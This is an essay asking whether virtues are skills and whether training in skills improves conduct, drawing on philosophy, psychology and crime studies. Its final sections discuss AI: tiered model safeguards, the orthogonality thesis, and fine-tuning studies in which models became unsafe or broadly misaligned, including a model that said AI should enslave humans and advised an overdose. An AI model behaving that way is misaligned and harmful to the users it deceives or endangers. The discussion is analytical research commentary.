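Gary Watson gave the example of a half-hearted tennis player. An expert who can't be bothered to try today may play no better than an average club member. She is still an expert, and she can prove it by playing properly tomorrow. But if a man spends his visit to his sick mother looking at his phone, being attentive the next day doesn't show that he was perfectly kind all along.

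A surgeon might pay close attention to her patients' welfare only because she will not get rich unless they recover. This motive doesn't make her any less expert. But if we discovered that someone had done every apparently kind act for a selfish purpose, we would stop thinking of him as kind.

The last case is a chess master who loses a game on purpose as part of an illegal betting scheme. As in the voluntary-error test, the deliberate loss doesn't count against her skill, and losing without arousing suspicion may even take considerable skill. But someone who has been cruel can't show that he is really kind by pointing out that he did it on purpose.

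Robert Roberts disputes this contrast for some virtues. He thinks a person who chooses not to exercise patience can still deny that he *lacks* patience. Stichter replies that choosing not to be patient when morality requires patience looks like a failure to be patient. The answer may depend on whether morality does require patience in the case at hand, and it presumably didn't for the teacher who lost her temper on purpose. A father who shouts at his daughter because that is easier than listening to her is not being patient, even if he could have listened.

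Stichter answers all three cases by judging the performer as well as the performance. He takes this from Watson, who says that someone can be good at tennis without being a good tennis player. A good tennis player is also committed to the game and responds to its demands. The half-hearted expert lacks this commitment, as does an emergency room doctor who leaves a patient untreated because she doesn't feel like treating him. The chess master who throws the game is more skilled than an opponent who tries hard and blunders, but the opponent is more committed to chess. Stichter argues that once we consider commitment, we judge skilled people much as we judge virtuous ones.

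This works well for tennis and chess, but less well for the surgeon. Stichter says we would not think her a good doctor if greed made her more likely to recommend expensive and unnecessary operations. That is true, but in the original example she gave her patients the treatment they needed, and most of them would call her a good doctor even if they knew her motive. But a man's friends would not call him kind if he did favours only to get something in return, even if the favours were useful.

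### Are virtues the moral skills?

Stichter concludes that the virtues are the moral subset of skills. James Wallace had argued that virtues can't be skills, because every virtue is valuable and some skills are not. Linda Zagzebski rejects the skill model herself, but she points out that Wallace's argument fails because it shows only that some skills are not virtues. Every virtue could still be a skill.

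Zagzebski's point keeps the skill model possible, but it doesn't establish which skills are moral, and Stichter deliberately leaves this open. If a moral skill is one that deals with moral matters, a blackmailer may have one, since he needs to know what people feel guilty about and what they would do to hide it. If a moral skill must have a good aim, blackmail is excluded, but then virtue has a good direction because only skills with a good direction count as virtues.

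Stichter thinks that practical wisdom directs virtues toward good ends, and that virtues need it while other skills do not. A torturer or an expert in deceptive advertising could be fully committed to the demands of his practice without it. Stichter can therefore still call virtues skills, but he thinks the practical wisdom that directs them is not a skill.

G. H. von Wright raises a more basic objection in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), where he denies that a virtue is a skill in any particular activity. A skilled carpenter is good at carpentry, but people can show courage by climbing a mountain, giving evidence against a gangster or agreeing to a risky operation, and it is hard to find one activity that they are all good at.

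Roberts gives a partial answer by arguing that patience, self-control and courage are "virtues of will power", which involve techniques for managing one's own impulses. For example, a nervous flyer can learn to breathe slowly and think about something else during take-off. People can learn such techniques from a psychologist and improve with practice, so this looks like a skill. But Roberts thinks these virtues are directed at self-control and not specifically at good ends, and a hijacker might use the same breathing exercise.

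Roberts' answer is less helpful with justice. A judge may be excellent at sentencing but very unfair about housework. If justice is one skill, she should presumably be able to use it at home. If she could divide the housework fairly but prefers not to, her unfairness isn't due to a lack of skill.

### The retired doctor

Dougherty agrees that commitment matters, but he thinks Stichter has not shown it to be part of skill. Someone can be open to judgement for a lack of commitment without being committed. If we can criticise skilled tennis players for not caring about tennis, the players who deserve the criticism are both skilled and uncommitted. Their skill doesn't dispose them to play well in the way that kindness disposes people to help.

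He also denies that every skilled person is open to this kind of judgement. A doctor who retired last year may still know how to set a broken wrist, but it would be absurd to call her a bad doctor for spending Tuesday in her garden instead of seeing patients. The duty to see patients came with her position, not her skill, and she has given up that position.

Dougherty therefore compares the virtuous person with someone who is good in a skilled role. A role involves a continuing task within some practice, though it need not be a paid job. Someone who fills it well has the necessary skill and reliably carries out the task. In some roles, he adds, the best people are also committed to the activity for its own sake. He imagines Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and telling an interviewer that she doesn't care about tennis and was playing for the prize money. He thinks this would count against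 her as a tennis player, though it wouldn't necessarily make her a bad one. Similarly, a husband who treats his wife well for an ulterior reason is better than one who treats her badly, but not as good as one who is committed to her.

This gives a neater account of deliberate mistakes than Stichter's. An archer who misses on purpose in a competition keeps her skill but fails as a competitor, because competitors are supposed to try to hit the target. Being virtuous would be like being a good competitor rather than merely being able to shoot.

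Dougherty uses roles to answer the No-Bad-Ends Objection too. He replies that someone who is good in a role also has a definite end, which is to do well by the standards of the practice. A good doctor pursues the ends of medicine, and a good cobbler pursues those of shoemaking. A cobbler does not, as a cobbler, aim at a good life as a whole, but the comparison doesn't require this. If it did, being a good cobbler would have to be the same as being a good person.

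### The good thief

In a footnote, Dougherty allows that some roles, such as "thief", are bad for society. A thief might be excellent at opening windows and reliably come home with jewellery. He might love the work for its own sake, and be ashamed if he left a safe unopened because he was tired. He seems to have everything a good occupant of a role needs, including an end that belongs to the role. So having such an end doesn't keep someone from pursuing bad ends.

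Dougherty could reply that he claims only that commitment makes people better in *some* roles. He connects this with activities that are valuable in themselves, which he thinks may include creating art and playing tennis. Stealing presumably isn't one of them. But to exclude the thief in this way, we have to judge that stealing is not worth doing, and we can't derive that judgment from the idea of a good role occupant.

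A better reply is that the virtuous person's role is that of a human being, and the practice is living. Nobody can leave this role while alive, which helps explain why a just person can't take a year off from justice as a doctor can from medicine. The thief has this role too, so we can criticise him as a human being however good he is as a thief. Dougherty himself holds that we use ethical virtue to judge our various roles and fit them into a coherent life.

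This makes the comparison more plausible, but the direction toward good ends now depends on what living well requires. The thief may think the best human life is one in which he never has to obey an employer. He would then agree that he has the role of a human being and think he was filling it admirably. To show that he is wrong, we need to say what he owes the people he robs, not only how roles are structured.

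### Does real expertise include caring?

Birondo thinks Stichter gives up too much by leaving motivation out of ordinary skills, which he calls an "anemic" conception of skill. He prefers a robust conception of expertise that includes the right motivation and an ability to judge what the end of the practice requires. He thinks a surgeon's half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations count against her expertise and not merely her character. He also imagines a prosecutor whose procedural violations cause a mistrial, so that a war criminal eventually goes free, and he thinks that learning she did this on purpose would not restore our confidence in her.

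Birondo asks why only moral virtues should need a kind of practical intelligence that includes motivation. Importance to people's lives can't be the reason, because other skills matter too. A careless surgeon does more damage than someone who eats too much chocolate, even though moderation is supposed to be a virtue. Saying that a skill has a fixed end isn't enough either, since a doctor still has to judge what pursuing health means for a patient who is suffering incurably and asks to come off life support.

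He suggests that Aristotle overlooked robust expertise partly because of where he lived. Well-bred Athenians in a slave economy would naturally care about what a craftsman made and not about the spirit in which he made it. This may explain why Aristotle drew such a sharp contrast between craft and virtue, but the contrast could still be correct.

The prosecutor example is persuasive if having confidence in someone's expertise means being willing to rely on her. But someone who wanted to sabotage a trial undetected would need exactly such an expert and would have full confidence in her. It seems useful to have a word for the ability he would hire her for, and "skill" is the obvious choice.

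One of Birondo's sporting examples has the same problem. In a story he describes as apparently true, the basketball player Samuel Dalembert was averaging 8.6 rebounds a game. Before the last game of the season, a coach told him that 18 more would earn him a $50,000 bonus, and he had all 18 by half-time. Birondo thinks that playing well only for the money counts against Dalembert's expertise. But a natural reaction is annoyance that Dalembert could have played like this all year, and that ability is skill in the anemic sense.

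Robust expertise does not have to aim at anything good. Birondo says that drug cartel hitmen could have expertise in his sense. He denies that they have real courage, because he thinks virtues depend on the goodness of a whole human life. So he can build motivation into expertise, but it is motivation to do whatever the practice requires, including murder in the hitman's case.

### What makes a fried egg good?

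An independent moral standard could condemn the hitman however well he did his job. Schuster (2023), in *The Skill Model*, argues that anyone who takes the comparison with skill seriously needs such a standard. This is a problem for a popular family of theories he calls agent-centred virtue ethics, which hold that right acts are right *because* a virtuous person would do them.

Agent-centred theories use virtue to explain why an act is right, although they may explain virtue in turn by what people need to flourish. This goes further than saying that a virtuous person is the best guide to what is right. An experienced baker may be the best judge of whether a loaf is done, but her opinion doesn't make it done. Someone who thinks that right acts are those that produce the most happiness could also recommend asking a virtuous person for advice.

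Schuster argues that ordinary skills work the other way round. A cook is skilled at frying eggs because she acts in ways that tend to produce set whites and runny yolks. She doesn't have to follow a recipe, and she may fail if the stove breaks, but her skill doesn't determine what counts as a good fried egg. She also needs this standard to learn, because without it she couldn't tell whether today's egg was better than yesterday's.

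Agent-centred theories therefore face a dilemma. If virtue is like frying eggs, moral standards are defined independently of the virtuous person, who is someone who reliably acts in ways that meet them. If moral standards are instead defined in terms of the virtuous person, virtue is so different from ordinary skills that we can't use those skills to understand how a virtuous person reasons.

Tsai's theory could avoid this problem, because he thinks that skilled people also decide what their ends should be. A competitive swimmer and someone who swims as therapy will understand the aim of swimming differently, and even a chess master would be unwise to make beating a supercomputer her goal. Schuster answers that a selfish man can't make himself virtuous by choosing an idea of the good life that leaves out charity. Personal goals also don't determine how skilled people are. A chess master who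 lasts forty moves against the supercomputer has played very well even if she hoped to win, and a beginner who achieves her goal of swimming one length is still not a skilled swimmer.

The dilemma seems convincing, but it is a problem only for people who want both the skill model and an agent-centred theory. Schuster suggests keeping the skill model and accepting independent moral standards. He quotes Foot as saying that we can call the acts of torturers and dictators wicked before we know what kind of person commits them. This seems right, since torture is wrong largely because of what it does to the victim, and we don't need to refer to a virtuous person's character to see that.

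If virtue were skill at meeting good moral standards, its successes would be good, just as a cook's successes are good eggs. But independent standards can define what a person should aim at without motivating her to aim at it. A cook who can fry a perfect egg may choose not to, and a person who could do the right thing whenever she tried might seldom try.

### Is it enough to mean well?

In *Moral Incompetence* (2006), Adam Morton discusses people who have decent intentions but lack skill in dealing with moral problems. Suppose Martin sincerely wants to reconcile two friends who have quarrelled. He thinks honesty will help, so he tells each of them exactly what the other has been saying about her, and they stop speaking to each other and to him. He made much the same mistake with his sisters last Christmas.

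*Virtue as a Skill* describes Ernest Sosa's example of an archer whose good shot misses because of a gust of wind. Unlike the archer, Martin isn't just unlucky. His plan would have been bad on most days, because he doesn't notice what people can bear to hear. If his friends had been so annoyed with him that they made up, he might have succeeded by accident, but that wouldn't have shown he was good at helping them.

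Martin's clumsiness means that he lacks the virtue of kindness by Zagzebski's definition, which requires both the right motivation and "reliable success in bringing about that end". Kant says in the *Groundwork* that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, but he means a will that uses every means in its power, not a mere wish. If Martin has never asked his sisters what went wrong at Christmas, he may not have a good will in this sense either.

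Reliable success can't mean perfection, because then nobody would be kind. *Virtue as a Skill* accepts that full virtue would be rare if it required expertise, but points out that we don't have to expect expertise from everyone. The law requires drivers to be competent, and only a few become experts. Competence is a sensible standard for kindness too. A kind person doesn't have to be a brilliant mediator, as long as she knows enough to leave a delicate quarrel to someone else.

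A more difficult case is a woman who tries for years to be more tactful, takes advice and apologises for her mistakes, but still upsets people whenever they are in trouble. It would be unfair to blame her, and in an important way she is better than a charming man who cares about nobody. But someone who had just had a miscarriage would probably not want to tell her first. People in that situation want a kind friend to have some idea of what to say.

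So competence seems to be part of virtue, but learning it wouldn't by itself improve anyone's intentions. Martin needs to learn which remarks to keep to himself, how long to wait, and which friend to approach first. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep the two women apart.

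## Does training that makes people more capable make them behave better?

If skill inclined people toward good ends, a course in tact should make someone who wants to keep Martin's two friends apart behave a little better, even if kindness never came up in the course. Philosophers mostly argue about this from examples, but experiments can answer part of the question.

### What would a fair test look like?

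Gorgias thought a boxing trainer was not to blame if a pupil hit his own father. A researcher who wanted to know whether learning to box makes boys less violent would learn little by comparing boxers with other boys, because boys who take up boxing may be rougher to begin with. She would need to choose at random which boys learn to box. Researchers studying an AI model can instead train two copies of it differently.

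One group of boys would learn boxing along with lessons about when it is right to fight. Another would learn the same boxing from the same trainer without the lessons, and a control group would spend the same hours playing football with him. The researcher would then measure how well the boys box and how they treat people, preferably by watching them rather than asking them.

Boxing could improve a boy's conduct in three ways. The skill itself might make him behave better. So might the habits and company that come with learning it, such as turning up on time and having a trainer who won't tolerate bullying. Boxing might also improve his prospects, since a boy who can earn a living in the ring has more to lose by being arrested.

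Only an effect of the skill itself would suggest that competence has a good direction, so the most important comparison is between the boys who learned only boxing and those who played football. If only the boys who had the lessons improved, the good direction probably came from the lessons. None of the studies below has every feature of this design.

### Delinquent boys and taekwondo

In *Martial Arts Training*, Trulson (1986) studied 34 boys aged 13 to 17 whose parents had referred them to taekwondo clubs. He classed them as delinquent based on their answers to a personality questionnaire, not on police records. He divided them into three groups matched for age, personality and family background. Each group met with the same instructor for an hour three times a week for six months.

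One group learned traditional taekwondo, which included meditation, short talks about respect and responsibility, and a pledge to fight only in defence of themselves or others. Another learned a "modern" version that included only warm-up exercises, sparring and self-defence. The control group jogged and played basketball and football.

The boys' average score for aggressiveness was 3.9 at the start. It fell to 1.7 in the traditional group and rose to 7.2 in the modern group. The control group scored 3.1, which was not a statistically significant change. More than a year later, Trulson tested ten of the boys and found that all six from the other groups were still delinquent by his definition, while none of the four from the traditional group was.

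Taken at face value, these results count against the idea that skill improves conduct by itself. The boys who learned only to fight became more aggressive than the boys who played ball games.

But the experiment was small, and the group sizes Trulson gives (15, 11 and 9) add up to 35 boys, not 34. He didn't assign the boys purely at random. The person who gave the questionnaires didn't know which boy was in which group, but the instructor did, and he may have treated the groups differently.

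Trulson also didn't measure how well any of the boys could fight. He measured their conduct mostly by questionnaire, and a boy who has heard dozens of talks about responsibility knows which answers sound responsible. Even if the improvement was real, the traditional classes also had more meditation and less sparring, so the moral teaching may not have caused it. The modern group may have got worse because hitting people three times a week came to feel normal, which would be an effect of habit rather than skill.

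Later evidence about martial arts is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that the skill itself improves behavior. Dolan (2017), in *Martial arts training shows promise in reducing aggressive tendencies in youth*, reports on a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. The researchers looked at twelve studies and concluded that martial arts could help reduce aggression in young people. But a boy at a good club also gets a strict coach and new friends, and either might calm him down. Lorenz (2018), in *Hierarchy, community and attachment*, notes that many martial artists credit their sport with getting them away from drugs or crime, but considers these claims largely unproven. Some may have joined a gym because they had already decided to change.

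### Teaching honest children to lie

Experiments with young children isolate the effect of a skill much better. The skill is *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think, know and want. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding and colleagues taught it to three-year-olds who had never lied in a simple game.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the sweet only by pointing to the wrong one. A child who won ten sweets could keep a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth all ten times and randomly assigned them to either theory-of-mind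 training or tasks about quantities.

In the theory-of-mind sessions, a child might open a pencil box, find no pencils in it, and have to say what somebody who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. After six sessions, these children had improved at such problems and were more likely than the others to lie in the game. The difference lasted for more than a month.

Six short sessions are unlikely to have changed the children's friends or prospects, so the skill itself probably caused the lying. But the children may not have become worse people. According to Ding and colleagues, they had been unable to lie before the training, so their earlier honesty was more or less a lack of skill. Fooling an opponent at hide-and-seek is also hardly wicked. Still, many of the children used their new ability to win a sweet, and having the ability doesn't seem to have discouraged them from lying.

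Other studies of theory of mind and lying partly support this. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review of research, describes a study in which similar training made autistic children and adolescents better at a deception game than those who had no training. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months, starting when they were nearly four. The children's understanding that people want different things predicted how their lying developed, but their understanding that people can have false beliefs, which is what the pencil box teaches, did not. So the effect of the training may depend on something more specific than theory of mind in general.

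Similar training can also lead children to tell kind lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*) worked with 66 children aged nine and ten in Shaoxing, China. A research assistant gave each child something disappointing, such as a rubbish bag, said she had chosen it herself, and asked whether the child liked it. Only children who admitted they didn't like it went on to the lessons.

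About half of the children then had four weekly lessons about what story characters were thinking, while the rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons ended, the assistant gave each child another bad present. The children scored 0 for telling the truth, 1 for a kind lie and 2 for a kind lie with a plausible explanation. The trained children averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21. All the children told a different assistant that they would rather swap the present, so those who had claimed to like it were lying.

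The effect had disappeared six months later, when the trained children scored 0.38 and the others 0.44. A different student teacher led each group, and only the trained children wrote stories of their own, so the lessons differed in more than their subject. It is also unclear whether the lies were kind, because a child who says "I like it" may want to spare the assistant's feelings or just to end an awkward conversation.

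But these experiments fit Aristotle's view of a two-way power fairly well. Children who understood other people better lied when they could win a sweet, and told polite lies when someone had given them a present. Gao and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Lee and Imuta, which found a small association between theory of mind and lying, about the same size for kind lies as for antisocial ones.

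### Bullies and office manipulators

A school bully may understand other children well and use that understanding to hurt them. In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton and colleagues (1999) questioned the popular image of the bully as an oaf with no social skills. They suggested that a bully may be a cold, manipulative expert who organises gangs and attacks people indirectly. They used a set of stories to test children's understanding of others.

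Whether bullies have superior theory of mind seems to depend on their age. In a thesis on young children, Monks (2000) notes that researchers had found this advantage in older bullies, but Monks did not find it in younger ones, who tended to be physically strong and unpopular. This makes some sense, since physical bullying takes less insight than turning a child's friends against her.

This research suggests that a child can be good at understanding people and still treat others badly. It cannot show that the skill makes a child cruel, because none of the studies trained the bullies in this skill. Bullying might instead give a child practice at understanding people.

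*The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté, DeCelles and colleagues, 2011) examined how people with different characters use the same kind of skill, in this case knowing how to manage emotions. In one study, people who cared about being moral tended to act more generously in a *social dilemma*, a situation where what is best for each person is bad for the group. This link was stronger among people who knew more about managing emotions.

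Their other study looked at Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own benefit. Machiavellian employees tended to treat their colleagues worse, and this link was also stronger among those who knew more about emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* cites humiliating co-workers as an example of how people can misuse emotional skill.

Côté and colleagues didn't train anyone either, and people who know a lot about emotions may differ from others in many ways. But their findings suggest that averages can be misleading. Suppose a course in emotional skill leads kind employees to do ten more favours a year and manipulative ones to do ten fewer. In an office with equal numbers of each, the average would not change, and a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the course had no effect. If most of the employees were kind,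 the average would rise, and she might conclude that emotional skill makes people good.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If Socrates was right that whoever has learned about justice is just, people who study ethics for a living should behave unusually well. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother.

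*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that the ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. They also did not consistently live up to their own opinions more than other professors did. Their behaviour matched their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

People may exaggerate their virtues in a survey, so Rust and Schwitzgebel also checked some of the answers. In *Ethicists’ and Nonethicists’ Responsiveness to Student E-mails* (2013), they found that more than 80% of each group of professors thought it was bad not to reply consistently to students' emails. Most professors also claimed to answer at least 95% of them. Rust and Schwitzgebel then sent the professors three emails and compared their replies with their claims. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, which reviews all their work on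 the subject, concludes that ethicists' behaviour is on average indistinguishable from that of other professors.

Their surveys could easily miss a small difference. If about half of the professors in each group do something, such as give regularly to a charity, the gap between 198 ethicists and 208 other philosophers has to be about ten percentage points to be statistically significant. A more serious problem is that the ethicists chose their subject. If people who have trouble behaving well are more likely to choose ethics, studying it may have improved their behavior until it was about as good as their colleagues'.

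The findings are still awkward for Socrates, because ethicists have practiced reasoning about right and wrong for years and have probably learned something about justice. He could reply that they don't have the kind of knowledge he meant. Aristotle would probably be less surprised, since he compares people who only talk about virtue to patients who listen carefully to their doctor and then ignore his advice.

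### Schooling, wages and crime

The best evidence that training improves conduct outside the laboratory comes from ordinary schooling. *The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2002) found that American men with more education were less likely to go to prison. This could be because boys who are likely to commit crimes also tend to leave school early. But states changed their compulsory attendance laws at different times, so some boys stayed in school longer because of a law rather than because they were unusually patient or law-abiding.

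Lochner and Moretti compared men affected by different laws and estimated that an extra year of school reduced the chance of being in prison by 0.10 percentage points for white men and 0.37 for black men. A one-year increase in average schooling was associated with almost 30% fewer arrests for murder and assault, 20% fewer for car theft, and about 6% fewer for burglary. Arrests for robbery barely changed. Arrests for rape rose, and Lochner and Moretti couldn't explain why.

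Lochner and Moretti also found that young white men who had finished high school were less likely to *report* having committed crimes. For violent crime the difference was about 11 percentage points, and it stayed nearly the same after accounting for test scores and family background. This suggests that the link between education and lower crime isn't just a matter of more educated criminals being better at avoiding arrest.

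Schooling probably reduces crime, but it changes a boy's life in several ways at once. He learns algebra, gets used to deadlines, makes friends and can later get a better job. Lochner and Moretti calculate that a 10% increase in high school graduation would reduce arrests by 5–10% through higher wages alone, about as large as the total effect they found. They say schooling may also make people more patient or lead them to spend time with different friends. Their method cannot separate these effects from any effect of the skills themselves.

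If better prospects explain most of the improvement, education should do less to prevent crimes that require education. Lochner (2004), in *Education, Work, and Crime*, makes this prediction with an economic model. In a simplified form, the effect of a little more skill on how much a person gains from an hour of crime, compared with an hour of work, is:

extra gain from crime − extra wage − extra earnings at risk from prison

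Suppose a bookkeeping course raises a man's wage by £5 an hour and his expected loss from imprisonment by £1 an hour. Bookkeeping doesn't help him steal cars, so car theft becomes £6 an hour less attractive (0 − 5 − 1). But if the course also lets him make an extra £20 an hour by falsifying accounts, fraud becomes £14 an hour more attractive (20 − 5 − 1). These numbers are invented, but they show how the same course could discourage one crime and encourage another without changing how much the man cares about his victims.

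Among American men aged 20 to 23 in 1980, 24% of high school graduates who had not gone on to college reported some income from crime, compared with 33% of those who had left after ten or eleven years of school. Lochner's model predicts that education reduces white-collar crime, such as forgery, fraud and embezzlement, less than other crime, or even increases it, and he reports that arrest data broadly support the model. But because surveys of individuals rarely cover fraud, he had to compare the average education of age groups with their arrest rates for white-collar crimes. His figures can't show whether the better-educated members of a group were the ones committing them.

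## Does making an AI system more capable improve its ends?

An AI system's "ends" here are the results it tends to pursue, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. Greater capability could leave those ends unchanged, just as a bookkeeping course can make a man's fraud more profitable without changing how much he cares about his victims. A system that gets better at bookkeeping also becomes more useful to a fraudster, even if it has no tendency of its own to cheat anyone. Whether people can use a system's abilities to do harm is therefore a separate question from whether its own tendencies improve as it becomes more capable.

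Nearly all the recent evidence is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, then *fine-tunes* it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Its *System Card* (2026) adds that they have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's responses. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases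 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in fields like these can use it.

For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), those two earlier models had the same abilities, but safeguards kept the public from using all of Fable 5's. When a user asked Fable 5 about certain risky topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the blocked requests were harmless.

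Great ability does not rule out harmful use, so Anthropic has to decide who may have access to Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic vets customers, much as some ancient doctors taught medicine only to pupils who had sworn an oath. Both safeguards can fail because a customer or pupil can lie about his plans.

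Some of the restraint is in the model itself, however. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. But Anthropic had trained the model to follow a written statement of values, and it also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. So even this restraint seems to come from training meant to produce it, and the developer can leave that training out.

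The dual-use problem also limits what safeguards can do, because people with good and bad aims may make the same request, word for word. Fable 5.1 will search source code for security flaws for any user. Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can repair it or use it to break in, just as a physician can use her skill to heal or harm.

### Could a brilliant planner care only about the digits of pi?

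Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The thesis concerns a system's own goals, not its users'. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like latitude and longitude, where knowing how far north a ship is does not tell you how far east it is.

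By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Being good at finding means does not settle which final goal the means are for.
2. If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, a system could learn any number of facts without gaining a new final goal.
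3. If Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate, a system could still have other desires strong enough to override them.
4. Perhaps anyone who fully understood morality would have to act on it. But a system could be excellent at planning and lack whatever is needed for that understanding.

A superintelligent system might value only calculating the digits of pi. It would study physics and engineering to build bigger computers, and it would have no reason to stop if it needed the land under somebody's house.

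Step 4 makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also shows how limited Bostrom's claim is. Socrates could say that the pi calculator lacks knowledge of good and bad and is therefore not wise. Bostrom could agree, because his thesis is about cleverness. He also qualifies it with "more or less" because a very simple system probably could not have a complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

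The thesis also does not imply that a system's goals are unpredictable. Bostrom thinks we might predict them from what the designers intended or, if the system was copied from a human mind, from that mind. Language models might also acquire human values, because they learn from what people write.

### Do language models learn values along with knowledge?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that, for this reason, the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. His two main arguments are about intelligence in general and about how these models learn.

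The general argument starts from the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out what is relevant when there are far too many possibilities to check. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game of about 60 turns. The number of sequences is then:

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

No computer could examine every possible chess game, and ordinary life has many more possibilities than chess. Animals and people cope because their values direct their attention. A thirsty animal looks for water and ignores the pattern of the rocks. Heylighen concludes that real intelligence cannot be separated from values.

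This seems right, but it shows only that an intelligent agent needs *some* values. An expert burglar looking at a house notices the alarm and the open window, and ignores the roses. He identifies what is relevant to his purpose just as efficiently as a gardener does.

Heylighen adds that a system with only one goal would be too inflexible to be very intelligent, and that it could never finish removing every obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots. This is a reasonable objection to a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, but it applies less well to the burglar, who may also love his children, enjoy football and worry about his health. An AI system could likewise have many values and still give too little weight to the people it harms.

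The argument about learning is more specific to language models. Most published writing condemns murder and theft, so a model that has learned to continue human writing will rarely complete "Killing innocent people is" with "OK". According to Heylighen, the model acquires facts and values together and gives ethical answers by default. If someone asks it for the best way to produce paperclips, it will not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that plausible.

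But people also write propaganda, crime novels and fraudulent emails. A model that predicts human writing well must be able to continue both a fraudulent email and a sermon. It may therefore learn many sets of values without being committed to the good ones.

One experiment gives some evidence about the default. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, only to be helpful. When they asked it for help with things like harassment, weapons and cybercrime, more than 90% of its responses were unsafe. Yet the model already tended to agree with statements typical of virtue ethics, such as one about striving to develop honesty, courage and compassion. It had apparently learned how people talk about virtue without learning to act on it, like Aristotle's patients who listen to the doctor but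 ignore his advice.

Heylighen could reply that training in helpfulness had weakened a better default, and he accepts that models need "guardrails" against users with bad intentions. But if modest training in doing what users ask can weaken that default, the values a model picks up from human writing offer little protection on their own.

### "Can come apart" and "usually come apart"

Some of the disagreement between Bostrom and Heylighen disappears once we ask whether each needs a claim about what is possible or about what is usual. A surgeon could be brilliant and cruel even if nearly every surgeon were kind. Whether skilled surgeons are usually kind depends on who becomes a surgeon and how hospitals train them.

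The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a system can be intelligent without having good goals. That is enough to refute the idea that competence by itself guarantees good ends. To show that the next powerful AI system will probably be dangerous, one would also have to show that the methods developers actually use are likely to produce bad goals, or that the developers will fail to notice them.

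Bostrom goes a little further in the same paper, saying that a system that cares only about pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This made some sense in 2012, when it was natural to imagine a programmer writing a goal from scratch. It is less convincing for language models, which are much better at discussing human welfare than at calculating pi.

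To refute the thesis, Heylighen would have to show that a capable language model *cannot* have bad ends. His evidence is about what human writing is usually like, so it supports at most the claim that such models usually have tolerable ends. If that claim is true, the paperclip story is a poor prediction. But his evidence does not justify his statement that there is zero probability of a model suggesting human flesh, and an experiment from 2025 suggests that a model's tendencies can get worse quite easily.

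### Insecure code, with and without an excuse

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code. In each, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and does not mention the flaw. The examples contain nothing about ethics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model about other topics. On eight selected questions, it gave what they call *misaligned* answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders as dinner guests, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The eight questions were not typical, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set chosen in advance.

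The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for needing it, such as a class on computer security. A model fine-tuned on these examples also learned to write insecure code, but showed almost no misalignment on the other questions. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned either.

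The harmful code was the same in both cases, so practice in writing it cannot explain the difference. In the first set of examples the assistant betrays someone who trusts it, and in the second it helps a teacher. We would expect the same of people. A medical student who learns about fatal doses from a lecture on poisoning does not usually become a worse person, but one whose teacher had him quietly give those doses to patients probably would.

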